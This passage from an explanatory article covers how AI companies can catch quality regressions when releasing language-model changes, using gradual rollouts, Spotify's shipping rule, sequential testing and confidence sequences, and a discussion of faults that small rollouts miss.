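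The tested software should match the public version too. Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all internal users to the setup that customers had and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations, so a team that tests one combination and ships another may learn little about the version its customers use. For programming agents, the test machine also matters. Anthropic points out that two agents with different computing resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

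### What a gradual rollout adds

In a gradual rollout, the company gives the candidate to a small share of users and expands that share as evidence accumulates. This tests the candidate on real traffic, which passes through the production routers and includes sessions that people resume after a break. Anthropic was already using canary groups in 2025 and faults still reached users, so the company also needs a control group and a rule for deciding whether the candidate has passed.

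*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix randomly assigned users to a new version of its application or the existing one. Assigning users rather than single requests also suits language models, because a fault such as the caching bug carries over from one message to the next. The analysis should then treat each user, not each message, as one observation.

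Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg set out Spotify's rule for such experiments in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Spotify recommends shipping a change only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric, which the change was meant to improve, is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric, which the change must not harm, passes a non-inferiority test.
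3. No metric is significantly worse.
4. No check on the quality of the experiment fails.

The success metric for a cheaper decoding method might be the cost per finished task. The guardrails might include the share of tasks finished and the share of code edits that users undo. One quality check compares the number of users in each group with the number the company meant to assign. If the candidate's group is unexpectedly small, the application may be crashing before it records a result.

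The third condition can conflict with the second, because a candidate can be both non-inferior and significantly worse. Schultzberg and colleagues include the third condition partly to guard against margins that are too wide. If both tests use the 5% level, the conditions cannot conflict in an experiment sized for 80% power, because the candidate passes the non-inferiority test only if its measured loss is below 0.84 standard errors, and a loss is significant only above 1.645. A conflict becomes possible once the experiment has about 1.75 times the planned number of users. The third condition can then block a change whose small loss the company had chosen to accept, so a company making such a trade should decide beforehand which condition takes priority.

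Requiring every guardrail to pass also makes good changes harder to ship, as it does with benchmarks. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated real improvements with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails. Only about 26% of them passed the full rule when the experiments were sized without accounting for this problem, and 86% passed when each experiment was large enough to account for it.

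In August 2026, Spotify reported that it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect a regression. Most of Spotify's changes presumably do not involve language models, and some of the alarms may be false, but the figure suggests that many changes still have flaws when they reach a live test.

### Checking the results early

If a team tests the data every day during a rollout and stops as soon as the result looks clear, its error rate will be higher than the 5% an ordinary test has when run once. Suppose a candidate's true loss is exactly at the margin. The team runs a non-inferiority test halfway through and launches if the candidate passes. Otherwise, it tests again at the end. The candidate has a 5% chance of passing the first test and about an 8% chance of passing at least one of the two.

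The table gives the error rates for equally spaced checks. The last column is for a two-sided significance test at the 5% level.

| Number of checks | Chance that a candidate at the margin passes a non-inferiority test | Chance that a harmless candidate triggers a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 13% | 14% |
| 10 | 17% | 19% |

Constant checking causes far more false alarms. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 experiments in which the two versions were identical, and tested the data after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One standard test produced false alarms in 64 of the experiments, and another did so in 57. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, produced none.

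The sequential test uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated as the data arrive. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one time chosen in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value, so the team can check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

The drawback is wider intervals. With 10,000 observations per version, the formula that Lindon and colleagues use gives intervals about twice as wide as the matching fixed-sample formula, so the same precision takes roughly four times as much data. Planning a few checks and dividing the error rate among them needs less data. Five non-inferiority tests at the 1% level keep the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%, and need at most 62% more data than a single test at the 5% level to maintain 80% power.

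At Netflix, the sequential method took 11 seconds to find a bug that stopped videos from playing, and about 65 seconds to find an increase in video start times. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. A company serving a language model should expect such speed only for obvious failures, because it may take hours to learn whether a programming task succeeded.

Lindon and colleagues also compare whole distributions instead of averages, since a few very long delays can matter more than a small delay for everyone. The same concern applies to a language model whose worst answers get worse. Their test can stop with a favourable result once it shows that the two distributions differ by less than a chosen tolerance. By their formula, however, a tolerance of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence requires at least 82,000 observations per version.

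A company can check for harm continuously with a sequential test and still run an ordinary non-inferiority test once, at the planned end. The harm checks don't increase the chance of a false pass, because the company never launches a candidate whose test it stopped early. Spotify (2020) similarly recommends running experiments for the full planned period unless harmful side effects appear, partly because people's behavior varies by day of the week.

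Even a sequential test can fail if the company measures each user repeatedly. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) warns that false positives can rise substantially when analysts look at a participant's results before all of that participant's measurements are in. To avoid this, the company could measure every user for a fixed period after they join the experiment, such as seven days, and include them in the analysis only when that period is over.

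Other sequential methods suit particular kinds of data. *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek) handles counts, such as software errors, whose underlying rates change over time. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* (Lindon and Kallus) gives intervals for the difference between two event rates. Either method could be used to monitor unexpected characters or failed tool calls. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that regression adjustment, which removes some of the variation due to other measured factors, shortened a canary test at a streaming company.

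### Faults that a rollout can miss

During a rollout, a company can detect only damage that affects something it measures. If users cannot recognise wrong answers, their ratings will not reflect the loss. Damage is even harder to detect in automated work, where nobody reads each response. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ wrote that quality drops in automated pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". By then, the company may have finished its rollout.

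A small rollout may include too few rare situations to reveal a bug that affects them. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a day, 2% of sessions resume after a long break, and the candidate receives 1% of all sessions. The candidate then handles about 20 resumed sessions a day. If a bug ruined a tenth of these, there would be about two failures a day, which the company could easily overlook. To catch such a bug, the company can run the rollout for longer or test resumed sessions separately before launch.

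Some faults appear only at certain batch sizes, as the top-k bug did. A candidate that serves 1% of traffic may process requests in smaller batches than it will after launch, so a small rollout can miss these faults. Before expanding the rollout, the company should send enough traffic to some of the candidate's servers to produce batches of normal size.

A fault can also start or grow after a rollout has ended. Anthropic's routing error had existed for more than three weeks when a traffic change made it much worse. Keeping a small random group on the old configuration for several weeks after launch would help the company detect delayed effects of the candidate. But if both groups' requests go through the same faulty router, both groups will get worse responses, and comparing them may not reveal the fault. Anthropic therefore plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production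 systems. The company can compare those scores with earlier results from the same configuration if it keeps the questions and the grader the same.
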